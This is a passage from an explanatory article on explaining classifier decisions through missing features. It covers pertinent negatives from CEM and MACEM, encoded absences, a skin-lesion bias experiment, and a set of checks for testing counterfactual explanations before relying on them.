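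Using absent features as evidence makes sense for similar classes. If a Border collie's snout is partly hidden, the network can recognise the dog more confidently when it detects nothing specific to a Leonberger. Distinguishing a dog from a car doesn't require this check. Dhurandhar and colleagues also expected pertinent negatives to be most useful for similar classes.

The evidence for this pattern is a set of pictures that make the units look more consistent than they are. Hesse and colleagues chose three of each unit's eight least activating patches by hand so that each set showed a single concept. The full sets of eight show that at least two of the units encode the absence of several different things.

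The patches could be described more systematically. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026), a study of visual neurons in monkeys, uses a language model to hypothesize what a neuron responds to from the images that produce its strongest and weakest responses. It prompts the model to describe separately the features that excite the neuron and those that suppress it, in concrete visual terms such as "a glossy dark sphere" instead of "an eye". The same prompt would suit units in an image classifier.

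### A skin-lesion classifier that relied on a missing patch

Encoded absences can also hide a bias. In the ISIC collection of skin-lesion photographs, benign lesions often appear next to colourful patches. A network trained on these photographs may learn that a patch means "benign" and that no patch means "malignant".

Hesse and colleagues exaggerated the problem by adding an artificial patch to every benign training image but to no malignant ones. On test images without patches, the resulting network classified 99% of the malignant lesions and 96% of the benign ones as malignant. Its overall accuracy was 51%, about the same as guessing.

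A standard remedy penalises the network during training for any attribution that falls on the patch. But the penalty normally applies to the map for the correct class, and the only training images with a patch are benign. It therefore discourages the network from using the patch as evidence for "benign" and leaves it free to use the patch as evidence against "malignant". Hesse and colleagues add the missing half:

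loss = classification error + λ(|A_benign| + |A_malignant|)

Each |A| is the average size of the attribution for the class in the subscript inside the patch on a benign image, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A_malignant is a non-target attribution. The ordinary remedy uses only the first term, doubled to make the comparison fair.

| Training | Patches on benign images, as in training | Patches on malignant images instead | No patches |
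|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 99% | 2% | 51% |
| Penalty for presence | 92% | 41% | 77% |
| Penalty for presence and absence | 89% | 59% | 81% |

The middle column is the hardest test, because following the learned rule gives the wrong answer every time. Adding the second term raised accuracy there from 41% to 59%, much more than it varied between training runs. The gain from 77% to 81% on images without patches is less certain, since accuracy varied by about 3 points between runs.

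A network trained without any patches also scored 81% on images without them, and Hesse and colleagues take this as a sign that their training largely removed the bias. But their network recognised only 43% of malignant lesions with a patch. That is up from 17% with the ordinary penalty but still below the 50% expected from random guessing, and the remaining bias is too large for a hospital to ignore.

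The improvement also depended on the setting. When only half of the training images had the bias, the second term raised accuracy on the reversed images from 46% to 64%. With a vision transformer, accuracy rose only from 56% to 60%. In every case, the user must already know about the patch and mark where it is. Hesse and colleagues also chose λ by testing on unbiased data, which someone with a biased collection may not have.

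### Cost, noise and imperfect insertions

Non-target attribution requires a map for each class on every image of the other classes. This roughly doubled the computation needed for training in the skin-lesion experiment, which had two classes. ImageNet, with 50,000 validation images and 1,000 classes, would require about 50 million maps. Hesse and colleagues suggest running minimisation first and computing non-target maps only for the images that supplied the least activating patches.

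They tried this with ten patches for each late-layer unit in ResNet-50. The average negative attribution was 178 on the selected images and 112 on random ones, nearly two thirds as much. Some of the attribution on random images may come from real suppressing features, and some is noise from integrated gradients, so a negative region is a candidate that needs checking.

One way to check for an encoded absence is to add the concept to an image that lacks it. Hesse and colleagues added the colourful patch to images of malignant lesions. The "malignant" output fell from −0.06 to −0.73, and the average negative attribution rose from 927 to 1,469. The fall in the output confirms the encoded absence more clearly than the attribution map does, because the map already contained a lot of negative attribution before they added the patch.

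Even this test is imperfect. The definition requires the rest of the input to stay the same, but a pasted patch hides what was underneath and brings its own background. Removing a concept is no easier, because something else has to fill the space. Comparing several random patches with several examples of the concept reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it.

Concepts also don't always correspond to single units. A network may represent "snout" as a pattern of activity across many units, or one unit may respond to several unrelated things. The definition still works if we replace the unit's activation with v · z, where z is the vector of activations in a layer and v is the direction that represents the concept. The user must find v first, which is a research problem of its own.

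What a low activation means also depends on the unit's activation function. With ReLU, it means that a feature is missing or suppressed. Functions such as tanh can also output strongly negative values, so a network could use a negative activation to represent a concept's presence. The least activating patches would then show what the unit detects, and the most activating patches would show what it rules out.

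### Encoded absences compared with pertinent negatives

CEM starts from one decision and searches for the smallest addition that would change it, whereas Hesse and colleagues' methods start from a unit or a class and search for anything that lowers its activation. Small changes to the four-pixel classifier show that either approach can identify a feature that the other does not.

Suppose A's weight on pixel 3 is 0 instead of −2. Turning pixel 3 halfway on still makes B's output equal to A's, so pixel 3 remains the pertinent negative. But it now does this only by raising B's output, so non-target attribution for A assigns it zero. To find it, we would have to examine B's output as well.

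Suppose instead that we start from A's original weights and subtract 4 from the weight on pixel 1 in all three classes. Every probability stays the same, but A's weight on that pixel becomes −1, so A's logit now encodes the absence of pixel 1. An absence encoded in one logit therefore matters to a decision only if the pixel's presence lowers the rival logits by less.

The two approaches would work well together for photographs. CEM cannot easily search through 150,528 pixel values without producing specks, while minimisation supplies recognisable patches from real images. A user could paste those patches into the photograph, keep the ones that change the class, and then shrink them or remove some. The border-patch experiment did the first part of this, but it always used eight patches and did not look for the smallest set.

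Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, search for small sets of concepts whose erasure changes a classifier's decision. They translate the classifier's internal representation of a photograph into that of CLIP, a model that represents images and captions in the same space. Each concept in a vocabulary then gets a strength, which is negative if the image's representation points away from that concept. Erasing a concept sets its strength to zero. The search keeps only sets in which every concept is needed to change the class.

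For some deer photographs, one such set contained "rack", with a positive strength, and "industrial", with a negative one. Erasing "industrial" raises its strength to zero, which makes the representation more industrial than before. This resembles adding a missing feature, although the strength never rises above zero. Erasing "rack" removes a concept that was present, so the pair is a mixed counterfactual, not a pertinent negative.

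A single decision can also have many of these explanations. With one combination of methods, Canizales and colleagues found an average of about 1,600 such sets for each correctly classified photograph of a car. They deal with this by counting which sets recur across many photographs of the same class. This makes the explanation less about the single decision and more about the classifier's general behaviour, which Hesse and colleagues study.

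## Checking an explanation before relying on it

A search for a pertinent negative can return a convincing explanation even when the classifier is poor or when slightly different settings would have produced a different explanation. The experiments published with CEM and MACEM do little to rule this out, so users need to test each explanation themselves.

### CEM's three experiments

For the digit experiment, Dhurandhar and colleagues trained a network that classified 99.4% of the MNIST test images correctly. They compared CEM's results by eye with heat maps from LRP and LIME. Some PNs are easy to recognise, such as a loop that turns a 1 into a 6. They also judged by eye that the autoencoder clearly improved many results. In the reviews NeurIPS (2018) published with the paper, one reviewer called such statements subjective and asked for measurements with several people. Another suggested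 the pointing game or patch removal, though both are poorly suited to missing features.

In the second experiment, a network sorted a company's invoices into low, medium and high risk with 91.6% accuracy. Experts judged the explanations for 15 invoices from each class. They accepted 90.3% of CEM's pertinent positives (PPs), compared with 88.2% of LRP's most relevant features and 86.6% of LIME's. CEM's lead over LRP is about two percentage points, or about one invoice in 45, which could easily be due to chance.

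The experts accepted 94.7% of the pertinent negatives, but had no competing method to compare them with. Randomly chosen missing events would have been a useful control. Most events on the list are obvious warning signs, such as a bank account in a tax haven, so experts might accept almost any of them as something that would raise the risk.

The percentages also can't come from simply counting invoices, because 40 out of 45 is 88.9% and 41 out of 45 is 91.1%. Dhurandhar and colleagues presumably averaged the answers of several experts, but they don't report how many experts there were or how often they disagreed.

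The experts judged, for example, CEM's explanation of one low-risk invoice. The company was spending unusually heavily with the vendor, which was on the company's register and had an identification number from the business-data firm Dun & Bradstreet. CEM's PP consisted of the registration and the number, and its PN was a vendor address in a high-risk country.

The expert agreed that such an address would raise the risk, "given that the invoice amount is already high", but the explanation doesn't include this condition. CEM tested the address only in combination with the heavy spending, so the address might make no difference to an invoice with ordinary spending. Rerunning the network without the spending event would test this. The expert's agreement can't settle it, because the expert was commenting on procurement rather than on the network.

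The third experiment used brain scans from 147 people with autism and 146 without. The network was about 61% accurate, compared with 50% for always guessing "autistic". Dhurandhar and colleagues explained its decisions for ten people. In all five people classified as autistic, the PNs mainly involved connections in the default mode network, a group of brain regions. In four of the five, the PPs mainly involved the visual network. The pattern was reversed for the five classified as typical.

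The reversal is presented as consistent with earlier research on autism, but it is weak evidence. The classifier had a single layer, so each logit was a weighted sum of the connections. A connection that favours "typical" over "autistic" can therefore be a pertinent negative for someone classified as autistic and part of the pertinent positive for someone classified as typical. A single-layer network trained on randomly assigned diagnoses should produce a similar reversal. Because the classifier was wrong so often, the explanations may describe a poor model and tell us little about autism.

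### Why a perfect score means little

In all three experiments, every pertinent negative (PN) changed the predicted class and every pertinent positive (PP) preserved it. Dhurandhar and colleagues conclude that people can trust the method to produce informative explanations. But the method keeps only PNs and PPs that pass this test, so it would also score 100% on a classifier with random weights.

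Knowing how often the search finds anything would be more informative. *Computing Rule-Based Explanations by Leveraging Counterfactuals* (2022) reports that CEM always returned a counterfactual on one set of census data, but other searches often fail. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026), Liedeker, Ell and colleagues used Alibi's prototype-guided explainer and found valid counterfactuals for 755 of 1,625 mushrooms, 211 of 423 people in an obesity data set and 25 of 60 heart patients.

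Leaving out failures can make a method look much better than it is. Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026), in *Robust to Which Model Change?*, tested whether counterfactuals still work after the classifier changes. On wine data, one method scored 93% when only the counterfactuals that had worked on the original classifier were counted. Only 73% of its counterfactuals had worked on that classifier, so its score across all of them was 68%.

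### MACEM's tests on five data sets

In the MACEM paper, Dhurandhar and colleagues again report that every PN changed the class, but they add two more informative scores. The ranking score is the correlation between a method's ranking of the features and the effect of resetting them, where 1 is a perfect match. The overlap score is the share of a method's most important features that also appear in a reference PN.

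The table gives the PN results for random forests, with MACEM first in each cell and the stand-in for LIME second.

| Data | Class changed | Ranking score | Feature overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 100% / 9% | 0.48 / 0.46 | 30% / 14% |
| FICO credit | 100% / 41% | 0.54 / 0.31 | 55% / 33% |
| Sky survey | 100% / 40% | 0.54 / 0.36 | 90% / 88% |
| Spinal conditions | 100% / 19% | 0.33 / 0.23 | 100% / 89% |
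| Smells | 100% / 19% | 0.82 / 0.65 | 75% / 52% |

On German Credit, MACEM's PNs always changed the class but shared only 30% of their important features with the reference. MACEM may have missed the best features, or there may be several equally good PNs, and the overlap score can't distinguish the two.

The score also favours MACEM because it can compare MACEM with itself. The reference was normally a training example that met the definition of a PN, but Dhurandhar and colleagues used MACEM's own PN instead if it was closer to the base values.

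LIME's stand-in was a weak baseline because it only removes features. In the four-pixel case, it would turn off pixels 1 and 2 but could never turn on pixel 3, the actual pertinent negative (PN). A fairer baseline would be another search that only adds features.

The blinded experts' ratings are better evidence. The experts preferred MACEM's PNs to LIME's for random forests as well as for the decision tree. For the forest, the finance expert judged 38 of MACEM's 50 PNs reasonable, compared with 19 of LIME's. The comparison of PPs is fairer because LIME's stand-in for a PP does keep part of the input. The finance expert accepted 41 of MACEM's PPs and 34 of LIME's for the tree, and 44 and 27 respectively for the forest.

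All 50 of the pertinent negatives that MACEM found for the decision tree changed the predicted class, so the tree and the finance expert may disagree about the 11 that the expert rejected. Those 11 are a good place to start looking for faults in the classifier.

A decision tree also allows a more direct check, because anyone can read the path that led to its decision. Dhurandhar and colleagues report that PPs matched the features near the top of the path and PNs those near the bottom for over 80% of the inputs in two data sets.

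### Eight checks and what they reveal

The easiest checks come first. If either of the first two fails, the pertinent negative (PN) usually needs correcting, while later failures may limit what anyone can conclude from the PN.

| Check | Failure it reveals |
|---|---|
| 1. Rerun the classifier on the changed input | The result was a tie, or rounding undid the change |
| 2. Remove or shrink each addition | Part of the PN was unnecessary |
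| 3. Vary κ, β, γ and the starting point | The search settings determined which features appeared |
| 4. Vary the base value | The result depends on what counts as absent |
| 5. Look for other PNs of similar size | The reported PN is one of many |
| 6. Measure realism | The changed input is unlike the training data |
| 7. Repeat with a retrained and a randomised classifier | The PN belongs to one training run, or doesn't depend on what the classifier learned |
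| 8. Ask whether the user can act on it | The explanation is correct but useless |

### Rerunning the classifier and shrinking the PN

The first check should be to run the classifier again on the changed input, in the form it would normally receive. In the four-pixel case, CEM returned pixel 3 at 0.25, where A and B tie. An ordinary image file stores brightness in whole steps from 0 to 255, and 0.25 falls between steps 63 and 64. The classifier still predicts A at step 63 but predicts B at 64. If the search returns 0.6 for a yes-or-no feature, the user should set it to 1 and run the classifier again.

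One way to shrink a PN is to remove one addition at a time and rerun the classifier. If the classifier still predicts the new class, that addition stays out while the next is tested. Restoring each addition before testing the next can mislead, because two additions may each be unnecessary only as long as the other is present. For one high-risk invoice, CEM's PN was that the vendor was neither on the company's register nor in Dun & Bradstreet's. Running the classifier twice more, with a different one of the two registrations added each time, would show whether one would have been enough to change the prediction.

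Once only necessary features remain, the next step is to reduce their sizes. The four-pixel search described earlier first succeeded with pixel 3 at 0.270. Repeatedly testing the midpoint between the largest value that fails and the smallest that succeeds would bring pixel 3 close to 0.25 in a few runs.

*CARLA (2021)*, a software library for comparing counterfactual methods, includes a similar redundancy measure, the number of changes a user could undo without losing the new class. When *Computing Rule-Based Explanations by Leveraging Counterfactuals* compared methods with this library, only AR and GeCo, not CEM, avoided redundant changes. In *FCx (2026)*, CEM changed the fewest features on all four data sets, but even a short list of changes can contain an unnecessary one.

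### Changing the settings and the starting point

A PN is more convincing if the same features appear under a range of settings. In the four-pixel case, increasing κ from 0 to 1 raises pixel 3 from 0.25 to 0.5 but adds no other pixel to the PN. If a small change in κ, β or γ replaces one feature with another, the explanation should include both results. A NeurIPS reviewer asked Dhurandhar and colleagues to explain their choice of settings or show that it made little difference.

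The starting point matters because CEM always begins with no additions and follows the slope from there. Suppose C's weight on pixel 4 is 20 instead of 3. Raising pixel 4 to 0.2 now ties C with A. This is a smaller addition than raising pixel 3 to 0.25, but CEM would still return pixel 3. B is the runner-up at the start, so brightening pixel 4 doesn't reduce A's lead over the runner-up until pixel 4 passes 0.15, where C overtakes B.

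Repeating the search from the same starting point would give pixel 3 every time, so agreement between runs wouldn't rule out a smaller PN. Starting with pixel 4 at 0.18 would find the smaller one. Running a separate search for each rival class and keeping the smallest result is more systematic.

Some methods also use random numbers, as MACEM does to estimate slopes. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, measured how much randomness affects a simple search that copies values from other records until the class changes. They tried 50 random seeds for training the classifier and 50 for the search, and averaged the number of changed features over 500 people in census data. The average varied more with the search seed than with the training seed.

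Hinns and colleagues also compared searches that could change any feature with searches that couldn't change sensitive ones, such as sex. In 25 of 100 pairs, the restricted search needed fewer changes on average. This would be impossible if both searches found the smallest change, because any restricted solution is also available to the unrestricted search. They didn't test CEM, but their result is a good reason to repeat any random search several times.

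The base value needs the same check, because the four-pixel pertinent negative (PN) disappears when white counts as absent. A report of the result should state which base value the user chose.

### Looking for other pertinent negatives

A user can look for other PNs by blocking the features already found and searching again. For the original four-pixel classifier, blocking pixel 3 leaves no PN, because pixel 4 alone can't change the class. If C's weight on pixel 4 is raised to 20, pixels 3 and 4 are both PNs, so an explanation showing only one would be incomplete.

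When a decision has several valid explanations, someone can also pick the most convenient one. Hinns and colleagues give the example of a bank that tells a rejected applicant to earn €10,000 more and work two more years. The bank doesn't mention that changing her recorded gender would also have got her approved, although it claims to prefer explanations with few changes.

Such selection is hard to detect. In one test, a provider claimed to choose the explanation with the fewest changes but secretly avoided any that changed sex, relationship or marital status. An auditor who checked ten cases would have found nothing wrong, but in a hundred cases, eight explanations had more changes than an available alternative.

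Hinns and colleagues therefore recommend standard procedures and reproducible results over trying to catch manipulation afterwards. For PNs, this could mean choosing the settings and the ranking rule before seeing any results, saving the random seeds, and reporting every PN whose penalty is within, say, 20% of the smallest.

### Measuring realism

A separate model is a better test of whether the result is realistic than the autoencoder that guided the search, because the search already optimized the result to fit that autoencoder. In *CEL*, Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues (2026) present a software library with 14 explanation methods, including CEM, and 18 data sets. They measure realism by log-density, which scores how typical an input is of its class according to a separate model of the data. Most of the methods they compared changed the class every time, so they also needed measures such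 as log-density to distinguish the methods.

A log-density is hard to interpret on its own, so a user can compare the changed input's score with the scores of real examples of the new class. If it is lower than nearly all of them, the PN probably shows how the classifier treats unusual inputs. The PN may still explain the decision correctly and reveal a fault in the classifier, but it shouldn't be used as advice or as evidence of what distinguishes the two classes in reality.

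### Retrained and randomised classifiers

Whether the old PN still changes the class after retraining is a separate question from whether a new search finds the same feature. Suppose retraining changes A's weight on pixel 3 from −2 to −1.8. The old PN of 0.25 no longer works, because the classes now tie at about 0.263. A new search would still return pixel 3, so the explanation is stable even though its exact value changes.

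Kostrzewa and Zięba trained five networks on each of four data sets and made 200 altered versions of each network. Some versions had different starting weights, some had different training data, and others had small random changes to the finished weights. They then tested the original counterfactuals on the altered networks.

On breast tumour data, 96% of the counterfactuals from a standard method with no protection against model changes stayed valid after small changes to the weights. Only 50% stayed valid after the model was retrained from new starting weights. Across the four data sets, this retraining changed only 4.6% of predictions on ordinary test examples. Counterfactuals are more fragile because they usually lie near the boundary between classes, as PNs found with κ = 0 do.

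The most robust method kept at least 99.4% of its counterfactuals valid in every test, but they were the farthest from the original inputs. CEM wasn't in the comparison, though raising κ involves the same trade-off. At κ = 0.2, the four-pixel PN is 0.3, which would remain valid after the change in A's weight. The larger change may be preferable for someone who will act on the explanation months later.

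A randomised classifier tests for the opposite problem. If a digit network with random weights produces the same strokes as the trained one, the strokes probably come from the autoencoder or the base value. For the brain scans, someone could shuffle the diagnoses, retrain the classifier and repeat the search many times. If the PNs were concentrated in the default mode network about as often as before, we could learn nothing about autism from the original pattern.

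### Whether people can use the result

MACEM's PN for the refused loan mentioned earlier included a lower instalment rate and no dependants. An applicant can ask for a lower rate but can't reasonably do anything about having dependants. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities (2025)*, a study with about 200 respondents, found that the two strongest predictors of satisfaction were how feasible the change seemed and trust that it would have the intended effect.

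People do not always prefer the smallest change. In a 20-person pilot for *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025), the closest counterfactual matched the user's choice in only 64% of cases. Liedeker and colleagues asked 167 people to rate 85 counterfactuals and compared the ratings with seven automated measures, including the number and size of the changes. Across all 85 counterfactuals, only one measure correlated significantly with ratings of overall quality, and the correlation was modest (r = 0.31). That measure compares how close the changed input lies to its new class and to other classes.

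Liedeker and colleagues conclude that people preferred fewer and smaller changes when the task was about mushrooms, but fuller explanations when it was about obesity. However, their rating scale ran from 1 for "definitely yes" to 4 for "definitely no". Unless they reversed the scale before computing the correlations, both preferences are the opposite of what they report. The sample was also too small to detect weak relationships reliably, but the study still shows that a good score on these measures does not replace asking users.

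Explanations can also fail to improve understanding. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions (2025)* reports that people understood counterfactual explanations less well than feature-importance explanations.

In *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026), Röber, Goedhart and colleagues gave 236 people an AI's estimates of house prices and asked them to estimate the true prices. Participants saw either no explanation, feature importance scores, a single counterfactual, or ranges of values. Only those who saw ranges did significantly better than those who saw no explanation. They also chose to rely on the AI more often when they had all the information about the house.

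The difference between ranges and single counterfactuals was not significant, so Röber and colleagues go too far in calling ranges clearly superior. The improvement with a single counterfactual was about three quarters as large as with ranges and narrowly missed significance (p = 0.079). No explanation made people significantly better at predicting the AI's output.

Ranges still seem worth trying for PNs, since they take little computation. In the four-pixel example, "the classifier chooses B whenever pixel 3 is above 0.25" is more useful than a single altered image. The user should test several values in the range, because a neural network might switch back to the original class at a higher value.

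An explanation may cite a missing feature that nobody would want to add. A doctor who reads that a flu diagnosis depends on the absence of sputum can still check whether sputum is really absent. The record may contain a 0 only because nobody asked the patient.
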